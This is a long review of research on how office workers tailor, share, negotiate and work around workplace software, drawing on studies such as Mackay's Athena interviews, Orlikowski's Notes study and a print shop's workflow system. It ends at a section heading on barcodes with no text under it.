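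About 78 per cent of the staff had made some changes, but only 11 per cent had tailored their whole environment systematically, and all of these were current or former programmers. The most senior technical staff changed very little because they had already used many systems and no longer wanted to play with a new one.

In *Triggers and Barriers to Customizing Software*, Mackay (1991) asked people why they had or had not made particular changes, and listed 31 triggers and 20 barriers. The table gives the most common, with the share of the 51 participants who named each.

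| What set people off | Share | What held them back | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing that they kept repeating something | 43% | Lack of time | 63% |
| Making a changed system behave as before | 43% | Software too hard to modify | 33% |
| Something had become too annoying | 41% | An upgrade had broken things | 12% |
| Seeing something they liked | 39% | No interest | 12% |
| Something had broken | 29% | Poor documentation | 10% |

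Mackay did not show participants a list, so these figures count only what they mentioned in open interviews. Someone who did not mention a lack of time may still have been short of it. The four months also included a reorganisation, an office move and a major software upgrade, which probably made people think of system changes more often than they would have in a quiet year.

When people said they lacked time to tailor their software, they often meant that they would not risk losing an unknown amount of it. One user said he tailored only when he had leisure because, although the change itself would not take long, his work would suffer if something went wrong. Mackay describes someone who has to finish a report by five o'clock. Automating part of the job might save her twenty minutes, but she gains nothing by handing the report in early, and if the automation fails she may not hand it in at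 all. Doing the job by hand is the sensible choice, even though doing so every week takes more time in total than automating it would have.

People usually tailored software only after something interrupted their routine. New jobs, office moves, business trips and, in one case, an earthquake made them stop and think about how they worked. Otherwise, they were most likely to tailor a program when it was new to them and they knew least about it. Mackay advised managers to create later occasions for tailoring by giving staff time to look at their own habits and compare them with those of colleagues.

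One manager observed that her staff wrote personal cheat sheets and so were "customizing themselves rather than the software". This is also appropriation in Dourish's broad sense, although a researcher who looked only at the settings files would miss it.

### Who borrows from whom

Every participant at Athena had borrowed files from someone else. More than three-quarters had received files from colleagues when they joined, and newcomers asked for them partly to get to know people. Borrowing saved time, and a file that already worked for someone was less likely to break.

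Mackay found that secretaries, the least technical staff, borrowed the most. On average, they had taken files from 3.2 people and given them to 0.6. Systems programmers, who knew the most about the software, had borrowed from 1.8 people and lent to 2.3. Applications programmers, a group of mixed ability, had lent to 3.8. To learn how to change something, everyone except the systems programmers liked asking a person at least as much as any other method. The systems programmers preferred manual pages and the source code, even for programs they did not know.

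Two groups of people shared their files. Skilled programmers tried out new software early and left their files where anyone could copy them, so they didn't have to talk to the people who did. Their files were complicated, and most of the staff found them hard to use. Mackay called the other group translators. They usually had less technical skill, but they talked to their colleagues, found out what they needed and made simpler files that met those needs. Most groups had one translator, who had taken on the role unasked. "If there's a vacuum, someone steps in to fill it," said a programmer who gave up the role when a newcomer showed an interest.

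Mackay had seen the same difference in an earlier study at the research laboratory of a large American corporation. Eighteen people there used the Information Lens, a program that sorted email by rules such as "if the message comes from this person, move it to that folder". One highly technical user wrote almost 100 rules. A colleague copied them all, found that they did not suit him and stopped using the program for months. Another member of the laboratory, who had no computer training, adapted a colleague's strategy and passed his rules to someone with similar needs, for whom they worked.

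The Athena staff wanted to browse one another's ideas and see which changes were useful. Kahler later built some of this for Microsoft Word. After interviewing 11 users, he added a public store for templates and toolbars, a way to mail them to colleagues, previews, and a notice when a new one arrived. All the testers, both experts and non-experts, could use the extension and thought it would help them in their work.

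### Gardeners and gurus

Few translators had technical training, so their files were more likely to contain errors, and these spread because translators also looked after newcomers. Engineers and architects seem to have managed better. For *Gardeners and Gurus*, Gantt and Nardi (1992) interviewed 21 users of computer-aided design (CAD) software and three managers at seven companies, from a three-person architecture office to some of the largest corporations in the United States.

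CAD users could tailor the software at every level, from editing a value to change the width of a line, to writing a macro that drew a circle with its centre lines already in place, to writing a program that calculated where parts should go. Most groups had what Gantt and Nardi call a local developer, a colleague from the same profession who had learned enough programming to do the harder tailoring for the others. Local developers had usually started because the software frustrated them, and then wanted to see how far they could push it.

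At one company, two engineers designing a lamp lens needed to draw a parabola, which their software could not do. They knew the mathematics but not how to write macros, so Mark, the local developer, wrote one for them, though he did not know the mathematics. He simplified the program's existing macro for an ellipse and rebuilt it around the formula that they found in an engineering handbook.

In three of the seven companies, managers had made this sort of help an official job. One large corporation called the people who did it gardeners if they supported mechanical engineers, and gurus if they supported electrical engineers. When a gardener found a useful macro that somebody had written, he tested it, changed it where necessary and gave it to the whole group. He also looked for new tools and maintained a standard set of macros so that people did not write the same ones repeatedly. James,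 a drafter turned gardener, described himself as a cross between two worlds. He said the information technology staff understood the computers but not the design program, while the designers understood only the design program.

Gantt and Nardi found no case in which users had turned to a professional programmer to adapt their CAD software, and they did not see the faulty files that Mackay had found. They attribute both findings to the ability of local developers and gardeners to write scripts and program in general-purpose languages. They also think that it is easier for an engineer to learn the necessary computing than for a programmer to learn the engineers' work. A full-time gardener may gradually lose touch with that work, so Gantt and Nardi suggest that some gardeners return to ordinary design work from time to time.

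The arrangement depends on finding someone who likes both computers and people. Steve, an electrical engineer, had written complex simulations that other teams wanted to use, but he told the interviewer, half joking, that he and his partner tried not to answer questions. The paper's sample also leans towards experts. Of the 21 users, eight were local developers and six were gardeners, so only seven were the people they helped, and four of those had never tailored anything. Gantt and Nardi conclude that the benefits of gardeners far outweigh their costs, but they base this on interviews and did not measure what either group achieved.

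### Spreadsheets as programs

The local developers in CAD wrote programs for colleagues who did not want to write their own, but with spreadsheets, such colleagues write most of the program themselves. An accountant who types a formula to add up a column and multiply the total by a tax rate is giving the computer instructions to carry out whenever the numbers change, although she may not think of it as programming. Nardi and Miller (1990), in *An ethnographic study of distributed problem solving in spreadsheet development*, write that people with no interest in computers do this willingly partly because they see the results change on the screen as soon as they alter a number.

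Nardi and Miller interviewed 11 spreadsheet users at length and looked at their spreadsheets with them. They found that most of the spreadsheets had several authors, and that people regularly talked about how "we" had built one. Nardi and Miller had begun with the usual view of the spreadsheet as a tool for one person.

Betty was the chief financial officer of a company with eight employees and had no technical background. She entered the data in her spreadsheets, wrote the basic formulas and designed the layout, using colours and blank cells to set off the important figures. When she needed a graph or a complicated formula, Buzz, a professional programmer who worked on the company's product, added it. She was the main developer and he was her consultant, whereas in ordinary software development he would have written the program from her description of what she wanted.

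People also used spreadsheets to pass on what they knew about the business. Laura, an accountant, prepared the annual budget at a maker of high-technology equipment. She looked for odd jumps from month to month and asked whether anyone could explain them. One month, for example, always had high costs and low sales because of an expensive trade show. She then gave the file to her manager, Jeremy, who knew the company better. He adjusted some of her estimates in the spreadsheet and added a page that compared the budget with the current year. Ray, who managed a finance department, made a template that each of his staff used to build a departmental budget, and he then linked the budgets.

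Typing numbers into a finished budget is use and adding a line for a new kind of expense is tailoring, but in a spreadsheet the two actions look almost the same. Kahler makes a similar point, that using a spreadsheet presupposes that somebody has written the formulas behind its cells. The clerk at the housing association had to leave her word processor and learn a programming language to alter it. A spreadsheet user can get a long way into programming without a comparable jump, which partly explains why so many people did. Nardi and Miller put sales of spreadsheet programs since 1986 at about five million, second only to text editors.

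### Who invents new uses

People can also put a technology to a new use without changing it, as the Bedouin did when they taped their own songs. Salovaara, Helfenstein and colleagues asked what sort of person does this in *What Explains Differences in Users’ Inclination to Appropriate Technology for Unconventional Purposes?* (2009). They surveyed 2,388 people in Finland about eight unusual uses of a digital camera, including photographing a map to carry instead of the paper one, scanning documents, lighting up a dark place and looking into spots the eye cannot reach. Respondents said whether they had ever thought of each use, whether they had tried it and, if they could remember, how they had learned it.

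On average, 54 per cent of the people who knew a use remembered at least something about learning it. Of these, 39 per cent had invented it alone and 21 per cent had learned it from others. The researchers then looked for what predicted knowledge of unusual uses. They included only respondents who said they took snapshots, to limit the effect of enthusiasm for photography. People who understood the technology well or exchanged ideas with others knew more of these uses, as did men, younger people and those who often took pictures with their phones. Together these characteristics accounted for about a quarter of the differences between people. A liking for exploration did not improve the prediction once these characteristics were included.

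In *Learning about Appropriation from Information Systems Research*, Salovaara (2011) reported on continuing work on cameras and similar devices. Users seemed either to invent new uses themselves or to learn them from others, and rarely did both. Technical understanding and frequent use best predicted whether people found new uses and kept them up. The earlier survey had found that exchanging ideas helped, but this work found no similar link with a social style of use. The 2011 paper gives no figures, so it is hard to say why the results differ. The link with technical understanding is the safer finding because it appeared both times.

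Salovaara concluded from this that tools for sharing scripts, like Buttons, mainly help people with technical skills, who would have discovered many of the uses anyway, and do nothing for uses that involve no script, such as scanning a document with a camera. The Athena study only partly supports this criticism. The least technical staff borrowed from the most people, so sharing did reach them, but it worked best for them when a translator had simplified the files and was available to talk.

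These were consumers, many of whom the researchers had recruited through photography websites and camera clubs. No employer had told them what the camera was for, so it is unclear whether workers divide as neatly into inventors and learners. Salovaara cites research on computer use more generally, which found that people were more creative if they had broad computing knowledge and believed in their own ability.

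### Where tailoring breaks down

Translators and gardeners use their own time to save their colleagues time. At Athena, few managers knew that their staff were exchanging files, and none knew how much. Nobody rewarded this work, and one of the two managers who acted as translators received a lower rating for doing it instead of other duties. Mackay asked organisations to recognise the work, as the companies with gardeners had in effect done.

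Upgrades can undo the work people have put into tailoring. During the study, Athena replaced the program that controlled how windows looked and behaved on the screen. Of the 40 participants who had used the old program, 60 per cent adapted the new one until it behaved like the old, and another 18 per cent refused to use it. "I hunt it down and kill it with extreme prejudice," said one translator, who sent his group instructions for getting the old program back. The remaining 22 per cent learned the new program, and none of them had ever customised the old one. Seven of the non-technical staff in this group had not known that they could go back. So tailoring made people slower to accept a new version, because they were used to the old keys and would have had to learn new ones.

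IFS warns in *Tailoring Overview*, a guide for customers who adapt its business software, that more intrusive tailoring generally makes new releases less automatic and more laborious to apply. *Tailoring as Collaboration* (Mørch and Mehandjiev, 2000) describes tailoring as a long-term, indirect collaboration in which developers build a system and users then change it. In that collaboration, an upgrade is the developers' next contribution, but they usually make it without having seen the users' changes.

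Changes also stay in use after the people who made them lose interest. One Athena translator gave up the role when he was promoted out of his group, and a neighbouring group's translator had to take over. Some staff linked to a colleague's file instead of copying it, so their own system changed whenever the colleague changed the file. In the administration group, a manager found that the files a colleague supplied contained errors and confused people. She took over the role and told her staff to ignore his files, but she never told him. He had no reason to correct them, and anyone outside the group who had copied one would not have heard the warning.

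Even a change that works for one person or group can make software harder for everybody else to understand, as Dourish points out. He and his colleagues tried to solve this problem with Macadam, a prototype for managing documents. The bridge engineers' amended categories had the same drawback.

Mistakes are especially easy to miss in spreadsheets. Suppose the housing clerk keeps a list of unpaid rents with a formula that adds up rows 2 to 40. If she types a new tenant into row 41, the total leaves him out, but it still looks plausible and the program gives no warning. Laura's test of whether the figures looked reasonable would catch a doubled total, but probably not one that was two per cent too low. An error in a template such as Ray's would pass into every departmental budget built on it, and then into the combined figures.

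Colleagues provide some protection against errors. Kahler notes that Nardi and Miller's spreadsheet users looked for faults together, and a second person who edits a budget, as Jeremy did, may notice what the first one missed. But Jeremy was checking the estimates against his knowledge of the business, and a person can agree with every number in a spreadsheet without opening the formula that adds them up. Nardi and Miller did not count errors, so their interviews do not show how often the finished spreadsheets were right.

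## How groups agree on ways of using a system, and when they reopen them

The housing clerk could change her letter template without asking anyone because only she used it. If she and her colleagues share a calendar, any change she makes appears on everyone's screen. A group that shares software therefore has to agree on what an entry means and who may change it, and the agreement is useful only while most members keep to it. Grudin's *Groupware and Social Dynamics* (1994) attributes many expensive failures of group software to developers' poor understanding of such demands, rather than to technical faults.

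### A calendar for six people

Suppose a housing association gives a team of six a shared calendar that finds meeting times by treating empty slots as free time. Two inspectors, who spend their days visiting flats, keep their appointments in pocket diaries, so the calendar shows them as free all week. The clerk books a meeting for ten o'clock on Tuesday and finds that both inspectors are across town.

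After a discussion, the team agrees that everyone will enter the coming week's appointments in the shared calendar by Friday afternoon and mark private ones as "busy". The software hasn't changed, but an empty slot now means that the person is free, which is how the program always treated it.

Booking meetings from shared calendars works only if nearly everyone keeps theirs accurate. If each of the six keeps an accurate calendar on nine days out of ten, and their lapses are unrelated, all six calendars are accurate on only about 53 per cent of days (0.9⁶). If each manages 99 days out of 100, the figure is 94 per cent. At 53 per cent, the clerk will soon go back to telephoning people before she books a meeting, and the inspectors will have even less reason to fill in their calendars. They already had little reason, since they do the typing and the person who calls the meetings saves the time.

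One member can also upset the agreement by accident. The team marks site visits in red so the receptionist knows whom she cannot reach. A new colleague uses red for urgent appointments, and the receptionist turns away callers for someone sitting at the next desk. Using red this way would have done no harm in a private diary.

The team could build part of the agreement into the software, for instance by letting only a calendar's owner change it. But no setting will make the inspectors enter their visits, because the program has no record of a visit that nobody typed in. Pors and Simonsen, in *Coordinating Work with Groupware*, call the agreed rules the protocol and the software the artefact. They studied a large financial organisation whose working groups were spread over four countries, and saw fitting the two together as the main challenge.

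### Discussing the software inside the software

*From tailoring to appropriation support* (Pipek, 2005) describes two long-term field studies of groups that had to reach agreements like this, one in a German public authority and the other in a network of freelance consultants. Pipek concluded that people appropriate groupware together and largely without professional developers. Besides tailoring the software, they talk about it, show one another how it works and negotiate what to use it for, and Pipek thinks these activities make up the larger part of appropriation. The calendar team's conversation about empty slots is an example, and it left no file for a researcher like Mackay to trace.

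Most software has no place for this kind of talk. A team that wants to reconsider a setting has to discuss it in a meeting or by email, describing what is on the screen, and then someone has to find the setting and change it. Pipek proposed a "use discourse environment", which would put an online discussion, a representation of the tool and the controls for tailoring it in one place. In the calendar, the clerk could open the setting that determines who sees private appointments, read why the team had chosen it and propose another. Her colleagues could reply there and apply whatever they decided.

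Pipek built two prototypes for the kinds of organisation he had studied. One was part of an event notification service, software that alerts people to what others have done in a shared system. Workers have reason to negotiate its settings, because anyone who asks for an alert whenever a colleague opens a file is also asking to observe that colleague. The other, the Online Future Workshop, was for discussing a set of software development tools that several organisations shared. Pipek saw this as the harder and more typical case, since people increasingly worked with a collection of tools, and support for discussing only one of them would not be enough.

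Pipek drew recommendations for designers from the evaluations of both prototypes, but he also found a problem that better design could reduce but not remove. Users saw productive work as their main job, and talking about the tools was "infrastructural work". Someone with forty letters to send has little reason to spend the afternoon debating a setting, even if the team would benefit for years. Putting the discussion next to the setting saves some of that time, but people still have to stop what they are doing. Pipek's research was also interventionist, meaning he set out to change the practices he studied, so, as with Buttons, it is hard to know whether groups would keep up the discussion after the researcher had gone.

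### People who set the rules for others

Groups often leave this work to a few people. Trigg and Bødker (1994), in *From Implementation to Design*, studied how staff tailored a shared PC environment at a Danish government agency that inspects working conditions. The agency started with off-the-shelf software. The staff who tailored it adapted the programs to the workplace while also changing and extending how the workplace operated. Over time, they became more systematic in both what they produced and how they produced it.

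According to Trigg and Bødker, tailoring became part of the office's administration, with its own procedures, partly because staff needed to share the results. An inspector can give a personal template any name and keep it in any folder, but a template for the whole office needs a name that others will recognise, an agreed location, someone to answer questions about it and a rule about who may change it. The Buttons researchers had tried to establish a tailoring culture, whereas at the agency something comparable developed out of the work.

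The two researchers also treat tailoring as political. For example, whoever writes the standard letter to employers decides how firmly the agency addresses them, and an inspector who prefers a milder tone has to depart from the template. The researchers wanted professional developers to learn from and cooperate with the tailors.

*Shaping Electronic Communication* (Orlikowski, Yates and colleagues, 1994), an exploratory study of a Japanese research and development group, found that a few people strongly influenced how everyone used a computer conferencing system, in which members posted messages for the others to read. These people guided their colleagues' use of the system, modified its features and altered the setting in which the group used it. The researchers called this *technology-use mediation* and concluded that it made electronic communication more effective. In Orlikowski's later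 theory of enactment, rules come from repeated use, so mediators influence which rules other people's use will produce.

*Explicit and Implicit Structuring of Genres in Electronic Communication* (Yates, Orlikowski and Okamura, 1999) examines the types of message that members of a Japanese research and development group used in a new electronic medium. A small group of mediators, with official approval, deliberately shaped the types that the whole community used. Research teams also tacitly shaped types of their own through the way their members wrote to one another. A newcomer could presumably ask a mediator about the community's types, but would have to learn a team's own by reading its messages.

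Official approval gave these mediators time and authority that Athena's self-appointed translators lacked. Orlikowski and colleagues recommend mediation because organisations keep changing, and a general communication tool needs somebody's continuing attention to keep suiting them. However, a convention set by two or three enthusiasts may suit them better than the rest of the group, and a study of one group whose mediators did well gives little evidence of how often that happens.

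### Short bursts and long routines

Groups rarely give a new technology continuing attention, according to Tyre and Orlikowski (1994) in *Windows of Opportunity*. They studied new technologies for producing goods and services in three manufacturing and service organisations. Users explored and modified a technology during a relatively brief window of opportunity after it went into operation. Then routine set in, and the technology and the habits around it tended to "congeal", often with problems still unsolved. Later changes came in episodes, when something unexpected happened or users discovered something new. This pattern was much more uneven than the gradual learning curve researchers had usually assumed.

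*Exploiting Opportunities for Technological Improvement in Organizations*, an article for managers, puts the length of the first burst at a few months, after which effort and attention drop dramatically. With the calendar, for example, the team will discuss in the second week why the inspectors appear to be free. If the team does nothing, six months later the clerk will routinely telephone the inspectors and teach her replacement to do the same. Neither of them would then describe the calls as a fault in the calendar. If the inspectors move to another building and stop answering their desk phones, the question comes up again.

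Tyre and Orlikowski argue that improvement seemed gradual because most researchers had measured it across whole firms or factories. If a factory installs one new machine a month and adjusts each machine only in its first two months, workers will soon be adjusting two machines in any given month, and the factory's records will show steady improvement. Yet a machine installed two years ago will have gone unchanged for twenty-two months.

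Adapting a technology also disrupts ordinary work, as *The episodic process of learning by using* (1996) argues, and the disruption helps to explain why people confine adapting to short periods. The Athena staff who tailored their software after an office move or an upgrade fit the pattern, because the interruption had already stopped their work. In the article for managers, Tyre and Orlikowski contrast European and American firms, where adaptation happened in bursts, with Japanese firms, where managers deliberately used this pattern to their advantage.

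Some interruptions come from outside and affect everyone at once. *Employee Proactive Adaptive Behavior during an Abrupt Change* (2025) is a qualitative study of office workers who moved to digital collaboration during the Covid-19 pandemic. The change was unplanned and partly unmanaged, so workers had to decide for themselves how to collaborate.

### Two years in a support department

A year after *Windows of Opportunity*, *Evolving with Notes* (Orlikowski, 1995) described Zeta's customer support department, where change seemed continuous. In the second half of 1994, two years after the department adopted its Notes application, Orlikowski interviewed 37 people there and in related departments and sat with specialists as they worked.

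Some of the changes affected how the specialists divided the work. At first the specialist who answered a call kept it until the customer had an answer. Managers noticed that Notes made it easy to transfer a case, so they had the junior specialists take all the calls and gave each a senior partner to pass the difficult ones to. The juniors mostly kept their calls because they did not want to burden their partners, wanted to feel competent, and thought they would learn less by watching someone else solve the problem. The managers then appointed a senior specialist in each of the department's two groups as an intermediary, who read the incoming cases and reassigned those that had stalled.

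The specialists also worked out how far to trust the database. They compared several cases before accepting an answer, preferred solutions that a customer had confirmed, and checked with colleagues in person. Each case carried its author's code, and specialists learned the codes and gave more weight to careful writers. One specialist found a case that matched the error she was researching, but the notes were no help. Annoyed, she looked up the author and found that she had written it herself. Her colleagues retold the story as a lesson in keeping good records.

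Senior staff corrected juniors' entries and emailed them the reasons. Even so, the convention of checking several cases weakened as the number of calls grew. Newer specialists increasingly gave customers the first few answers they found without testing any of them. Nobody had proposed dropping the convention, but customers on the phone wanted quick answers, and specialists could get them from the database.

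Orlikowski and Hofman, in *An Improvisational Model for Change Management*, compare this history to a jazz band improvising on a composition. They distinguish changes that managers anticipate, changes that emerge as people work, and changes that people introduce deliberately in response to an opportunity or a breakdown. At Zeta, managers had anticipated that specialists would document their calls. The specialists' habit of adding unsolicited advice to colleagues' cases emerged as they worked, and the front-line and partner roles were introduced in response to an opportunity. In *Improvising Organizational Transformation Over Time* (1996), Orlikowski went further and argued that change is a normal part of organising, because people adjust their routines as they work.

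Orlikowski's account of Zeta seems to contradict *Windows of Opportunity*, which she had co-written, but the evidence from Zeta is weak on timing. The earlier study of the department ended in December 1992 and Orlikowski started her own in July 1994, so she relied on documents and people's memories for the eighteen months between. These can show that a change took place, but hardly whether the changes came evenly or in clusters. Several of the larger changes also began with a new installation, when Zeta extended the application to its overseas offices or linked it to new databases for tracking bugs, and each installation would have opened a new window for change.

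Zeta also had more interruptions than most workplaces. One manager said that monthly calls had risen in a year from 500–600 to about 1,200, and new products kept arriving. The intermediaries and the specialists who trained new staff read other people's entries, so their ordinary work included noticing when a convention was failing.

Some habits in the department did congeal. When the server that held the searchable archive broke down for two days, experienced specialists suggested opening the manual and testing the product, while some newer ones, who had only ever done support work through the database, did not know how to begin. Orlikowski recommended training people to work without the system as well as with it.

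The technologies also differed. Orlikowski recommends a continuing series of planned and emergent changes for groupware, which people can use in many ways, and contrasts groupware with order-entry, payroll and tax software. A support specialist can begin writing advice in a colleague's case without asking anyone or stopping work. Workers who want to modify a production machine may have to stop it, in which case it makes sense to save the changes for when it is already stopped.

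### A system that staff first avoided

Boudreau and Robey (2005), in *Enacting Integrated Information Technology*, studied an enterprise resource planning system that left its users much less room to adapt it. Such software combines functions such as purchasing, accounting and personnel in one system, and organisations often buy it to impose common procedures. A large government agency had introduced the system as part of a plan to transform how it worked.

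Staff at first avoided the system as much as they could, which Boudreau and Robey call inertia. Project leaders, fellow employees and "power users", colleagues who knew the system especially well, then prompted what the researchers call improvised learning. Later, staff used the system but worked around its constraints in ways nobody had intended, which the researchers call reinvention. The pressure to learn came from other people, much as it did among the conferencing users in Japan.

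The agency does not fit the idea of an early window well, because its staff did little adapting when the system was new. The two findings may be compatible if the window opens when people start using a technology in earnest rather than when it goes live. If so, an organisation that sends its support team away after the first few months may withdraw help just before staff need it. Boudreau and Robey draw a different conclusion, that people can resist an integrated system and reinvent its use even though it seems to constrain them tightly. They studied one agency, and a public body may find it harder or easier than a private firm to insist that staff use a system.

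### Who takes part and who can be overruled

Agreements about shared software usually start with the people who are present when it arrives. At Zeta, one manager and several specialists had worked with a developer to design and test the application, which probably partly explains why it was welcomed. Orlikowski also describes several groups that had less say.

The support offices in Britain, continental Europe and Australia received the application in 1993 and early 1994, after the Americans had spent a year or more working out how to use it. American specialists complained that overseas colleagues passed on cases without searching the database first and took days or weeks to answer questions. The overseas offices had the same screens and search function, but they had not taken part in the conversations that made searching before asking routine. The complaints come from the American side,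 and staff abroad may have thought the link was meant for passing hard cases to the larger office. Managers at Zeta had begun talking to their overseas counterparts about a common view of the work.

Zeta's software developers helped design its new bug-tracking databases but were still unhappy with them. People from product management and quality assurance also took part, and Zeta tested one database for about four months before building the rest. Product managers and testers liked the result. The developers had deadlines to meet, saw bug tracking as marginal to making products, and preferred their own earlier database, which let them search and analyse bugs more freely. They conceded that the new databases made them more aware of what other departments needed, but they had to give up a tool they liked and gained least from its replacement.

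Other departments wanted to read the support database, but the support managers mostly refused. They feared that salespeople would mistake a note about one customer's problem for a general solution, and that outsiders would blame specialists for wrong guesses recorded halfway through a case. A regional office that asked for access got a weekly extract about its clients instead, by fax and later by email. Managers gave access to some individuals they trusted, but said they would withdraw it if someone else took over the job. The user guide warned in red that anyone whose use of the system harmed the department would lose access at once.

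The specialists had written nearly everything in the database, but they did not control it. Managers read their entries when judging performance and counted their cases. Specialists became careful about what they wrote, and some left out remarks that might embarrass them later. Most accepted the monitoring, partly because managers had used the figures to argue for more staff. One called the database "my brag record". Others worried that managers would come to judge them on volume alone, and nothing in the arrangements would have prevented it. Orlikowski expected such monitoring to cause serious concern in a more competitive or controlling workplace.

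Managers can overrule workers most easily on access, assessment and the assignment of work, and least easily on how much effort people put in. Zeta's managers could order juniors to pass on difficult calls, but the juniors decided which calls were difficult. The managers could not have ordered specialists to look through colleagues' cases for problems they happened to recognise. The software also matters. *Groupware for collaborative tailoring* argues that the tailoring functions a system offers determine how much power its users have to change it. If only an administrator can alter the fields in a form, a team that agrees on a better form still has to persuade the administrator.

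Users who lack that power can sometimes get a formal say through a union, which can negotiate limits on monitoring before a system arrives. Some collective agreements on AI now include such limits. Zeta's specialists relied instead on their managers' restraint, and Orlikowski thought the specialists' attitude to being watched might change if the managers used the records differently.

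## Working around the system

Users who cannot change a system, or persuade anyone to change it for them, often work around it to finish their work. At the agency that Boudreau and Robey studied, one employee entered a credit card payment in a field meant for a statistical code because the system seemed to have no place for it. In *Theory of Workarounds*, a review that draws on about 300 articles, Alter (2014) points out that the employee did not know where the payment belonged. People can therefore work around obstacles that they wrongly believe exist.

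### From an obstacle to a habit

According to *A chronology of definitions*, a history of research on workarounds, attempts to define them began with Leslie Gasser, who studied in the early 1980s how computing fits into routine work. Gasser observed that every task depends on time, money, technology and attention, and he used the term "resource slip" for having too little of any of these, or the wrong kind. He named three ways of coping with it. People can *fit* the computing and the work to each other, for instance by moving a job to a time when the machine is free. They can *augment* the system with extra work, such as checking its results by hand. Or they can *work around* it by using it in ways its designers did not intend, or by doing the job by some other means. Alter retells one of Gasser's cases, in which engineering analysts knew that their software gave wrong answers for pipes carrying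 hot fluids. They got the right answers by entering the temperature coefficients as if the pipes would run cold.

Alter's own definition is wider. It covers any deliberate change people make to the way they work to overcome, bypass or reduce an obstacle. This applies whether or not a computer is involved, and whether people are pursuing the organisation's goals or their own. He excludes accidents, attacks by outsiders and formal projects to redesign the work. His theory describes the steps that lead to a workaround.

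Suppose a tenant rings the housing association on a Friday afternoon in January because her boiler has failed. The clerk cannot submit the repair form without the boiler's serial number, which the tenant cannot find. The clerk wants the heating back on that evening. She could ring a contractor without authorisation, wait until Monday for the maintenance office to look up the number, or type eight zeros. She types the zeros because she reckons that nobody will check the number before the engineer arrives, and that he will see the boiler for himself.

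In Alter's terms, the need for a workaround came from an obstacle and an urgent goal. The clerk then thought of the workarounds her knowledge allowed and compared their benefits, costs and risks, including the risk of being noticed. *A Situational Perspective on Workarounds in IT-enabled business processes* (2014), based on several case studies, likewise found that employees weigh risks against benefits. People may also consider ethics, and sometimes they reject every workaround they think of.

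The tenant gets her heating, but the association's list of boilers now has a false entry. If the manufacturer recalls her boiler model next year, the maintenance office will not know that her flat has one. Alter separates local consequences from broader ones because the person who saves time is often not the one who later has to deal with the false record.

The clerk might report the problem, and the association could change the form so that the engineer fills in the number on site. If she says nothing, she will probably type zeros next time without asking the tenant to look. A colleague might see her do it, and soon new staff would learn it in their first week. *Workarounds as Generative Mechanisms*, another study of several cases, describes how workarounds spread when co-workers see or hear about them. If an organisation has suitable ways of dealing with workarounds, they can become official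 practice or lead to a redesign.

Without such arrangements, a quick fix can last for years. One study that Alter cites found interns passing a list of workarounds to the next year's interns. At a factory Tyre and Orlikowski studied, engineers had trouble connecting a new grinding machine and set up a temporary manual procedure for the operators. The operators came to depend on it and prevented the engineers from removing it, so the factory never made full use of the precision it had paid for.

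Alter built his theory to fit the published examples, so it is unsurprising that they fit. He concedes that many of them give too little detail to confirm every step, and that he found none in which people considered a workaround and decided against it. We therefore know much more about why people go ahead with workarounds than about why they don't. He also calls the sequence of steps basically rationalist. It describes the clerk's first Friday better than her fiftieth, when she no longer weighs whether to use the workaround.

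### A print shop with two records of its work

Unlike the clerk, who dealt with her form in a minute and forgot about it, staff at a British printing company had to use an awkward system every day because their employer's contract required it. Bowers, Button and Sharrock (1995), in *Workflow From Within and Without*, call the company Establishment Printers. It employed over 2,000 people and had taken over the print rooms of a government organisation, "the Department", at one site in London and two in the north of England. The contract required the company to record work on the shop floor as it happened and to present reports from the system at monthly audits.

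The operators already had their own ways of keeping the work moving. Jobs arrived in their in-trays in order of delivery date, but the operators rarely did them in that order. Their digital machines could print one job while scanning another, so an operator would pick out a long, simple job, start it, and scan and clean up the originals for the next few jobs while it printed. Operators liked to start long runs before lunch so that a colleague could finish them and the machine wouldn't stand idle.

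They also started jobs before the order arrived, which the researchers call "jumping the gun". If a monthly report always had the same cover, they printed the cover before the contents arrived. They listened to one another's machines, because a change in pitch could mean a paper tray was nearly empty, and whoever was free could refill it. At one northern site, a window separated the shop floor from the counter where a worker called Mary served customers. When the floor was busy, workers could pass her a job by glancing at her and getting a nod back.

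The new system, PrintFlow PF2, consisted of a database in the office and keypads around the shop floor. Operators were to identify themselves and the job when they started a process, and again when they finished, adding the materials they had used and wasted. The software was built on the assumptions that staff would register each job before starting it, that each process would have one operator, and that each operator would do one process at a time.

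An operator who started a job early had no job number to enter, so the job did not exist in PF2. If staff left it out, the company would be charging for work missing from its own records. An operator who had logged a long run could not log the scanning done during it, although scanning took the most labour and the company wanted to bill for it separately. When three people shared a job, they had to decide whose name to enter, and the other two might appear idle. Someone who took over a machine at lunchtime had to log the work under the absent colleague's name, so the record did not show the colleague's lunch break.

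Entering jobs on the keypads also took time. A job with unusual materials and some waste could take several minutes, and an operator might do dozens of jobs a day. Two copies took about as long to record as 20,000, so the burden was heaviest on small jobs. Customers at the counter had to wait while staff typed.

PF2 did not control the printing machines, so operators could still work as before, but not while also producing the record that the contract required. The London site turned to a PF2 function called "gang job", which let operators enter the materials for a batch of small jobs as one total. The software then divided that total equally among the jobs. If a batch contained one job of two copies and another of 200, the record would show 101 copies for each. A job printed only on white paper might appear to have used 0.09 sheets of blue. The London staff could therefore use the function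 only when several very similar jobs arrived together.

A second function, "labour charge", let an operator record a process while another was still running. Operators had to enter the time afterwards, so they kept handwritten notes of their start times. Managers could therefore no longer follow the work as it happened. The London staff worked overtime every week from the start of the contract. In six months they cleared their in-trays within the working day only once, after PF2 had been out of order for three days.

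The northern sites also tried these functions, then gave them up. Staff there registered the jobs in PF2 each morning but did not use the shop-floor keypads. Instead, they wrote what they did on the paper docket that travelled with each job. At the end of the day, or early the next, one administrative worker typed everything into PF2. The company could still justify its charges to the Department, but it lost most of the other benefits it had expected, such as a live view of the shop floor.

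Gasser's three strategies all appear here, and each site used more than one. London augmented the system with handwritten notes and overtime, and worked around it with the labour charge. The northern sites worked around the keypads and fitted the recording into a time of day when it did not interrupt anyone. Bowers and colleagues do not report how accurate the records were or how much the arrangements cost, but the overtime in London suggests that the northern solution was easier for the staff.

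PF2 described printing one job at a time, each with a beginning, an end and a cost. Bowers and colleagues do not think this was simply wrong, since it is useful to a customer checking a bill, but the operators had to manage many jobs at once. The researchers suggest that such a system might be reasonable if a company allowed for the extra work when it bid for the contract. But the northern workaround made that lesson harder to learn. The Department got the reports it asked for, so it had little reason to ask whether recording the work in real time was worthwhile.

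### Barcodes at the bedside

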